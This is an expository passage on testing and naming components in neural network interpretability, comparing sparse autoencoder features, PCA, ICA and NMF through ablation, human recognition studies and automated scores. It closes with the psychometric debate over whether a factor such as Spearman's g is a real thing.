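
### Changing the score in ordinary use

The last check is whether the model uses the component as its name implies. The name should predict which behaviour will suffer when the component is removed, and which won't. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the score of the token "s" dropped most, as the name would predict, because "s" often follows an apostrophe in English.

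They also compared sparse features with principal components as units for such changes. In each sentence of their task, one person gives something to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ran the model on one sentence, replaced some of the feature or component values with those from a version with a different recipient, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the second version. Sparse features needed fewer replacements and smaller changes than principal components to get equally close. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage. On this task, information about the recipient was spread over more principal components than sparse features, which is a reason to be wary of naming any single principal component after the recipient.

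If the fictitious component's name is right, the model should have trouble speaking for an organisation when every score on the component is set to its average. Given 1,000 requests to reply on behalf of a company, the unmodified model does so 92 per cent of the time. Removing the component in this way lowers the rate to 88 per cent, and removing a random direction of equal variance lowers it to 91 per cent. The model therefore seems to use the component a little but mostly does not need it, perhaps because other directions carry the same information. Each part of the label "speaks for an organisation, also longer; can induce this but is mostly not needed for it" has now passed a test that it could have failed, so it is a fair label at this point, though less attractive than "formality".

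### How nameable components are

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could recognise what components stand for. They compared PCA with clustering and with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which writes each activation as a sum of directions without using negative numbers. They applied all three methods to the last feature layer of an image classifier, where activations are never negative.

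The 157 participants each used one method on one classifier. In each trial, they saw an image with one region highlighted and had to choose which of five concepts matched that region. The five concepts came from the same class of object, and each was illustrated by example images. Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

| Classifier and images | Correct, NMF | Correct, clustering | Correct, PCA | Confidence, NMF | Confidence, PCA |
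|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet photographs | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet photographs | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 79.5% | 61.1% |

Participants did better than chance with principal components but much worse than with NMF. On the ImageNet photographs, they made many more mistakes with PCA than with NMF but were about as confident, so a person's confidence in a name is poor evidence that the name is right. Of the three methods, PCA best preserved the classifier's original predictions when the classifier used only the reconstructed activations.

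The test may have been somewhat unfair to PCA because the example images all had high scores. This suits NMF, where a concept is either absent or present to some degree. But a principal component has two ends, and showing images from both might have made the contrast between them clearer.

Cunningham and colleagues applied their automated score to 150 language model features from each of several methods. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, a very small model, sparse autoencoder features scored far higher than principal components, ICA components, random directions or the raw coordinates. The lead shrank in later layers. ICA was about as good by layer 4, and sparse autoencoder features had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives in the final layer.

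Such differences may arise partly because the score favors components that are easy to describe from short excerpts. A component that responds to a single word shows its pattern in every top example, while one that depends on a whole paragraph may be just as meaningful but harder to describe. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each ICA component needed before it responded, and found that the components furthest from a normal distribution tended to need the least, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Cunningham and colleagues also note that language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

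A single principal component can match or beat a sparse feature at detecting a property of the input. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compared the tenth component with single sparse features as detectors of three properties of particle events. The sparse feature was better at detecting "clean" events, ranking a random clean event above a random other event 91 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the component. The two did about equally well on a second property, and the component was clearly better at detecting high-charge events.

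Comparisons based on automated scores also need large samples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same sparse autoencoder features repeatedly while changing the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanations, or their wording. With the kind of score Cunningham and colleagues used, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in scores for Pythia-160M, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores varied much less. A large difference between two methods' average scores may therefore be real, but one component's score from a single draw is weak evidence for its name.

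### Whether a factor is a thing

Psychologists argued about what components mean long before anyone applied PCA to a neural network. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who had used similar methods on fossils, attacked the idea in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He called it reification, because it treated a mathematical summary of correlations as a real thing.

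Gould pointed out that a strong first component can appear without a common cause. His age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese would produce one, because all three had risen over the same years. He also pointed to Louis Thurstone's work in the 1930s. Thurstone rotated the axes so that each lay close to a cluster of similar tests. The general factor disappeared, and separate verbal, spatial and other abilities described the same correlations equally well.

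Arthur Jensen replied in 1982 that Gould was attacking a straw man, since psychologists treated *g* as a hypothetical construct of the kind every science uses. Defenders of *g* also pointed out that it predicts success at school and work. In 1995 John Carroll, who had reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, answered the argument from rotation. He pointed out that Thurstone's abilities are themselves correlated, so a factor analysis of them produces a higher-level general factor.

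These replies make *g* a useful and reproducible summary, but they don't establish that it is a single cause. Godfrey Thomson had shown as early as 1916 that many independent causes could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random half of them. Two tests then share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component holds

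$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.5}{10} = 55 \text{ per cent}$$

of the variance. It would reappear in a new sample of people, and it would predict their scores on new tests of the same kind.

Researchers can change a component's score in a neural network and run the network again, which nobody can do with a person's *g*. This rules out coincidences like the price of Swiss cheese, but not Thomson's alternative. If someone could raise all 1,000 abilities slightly, every test score would go up, just as we would expect from raising "general intelligence".
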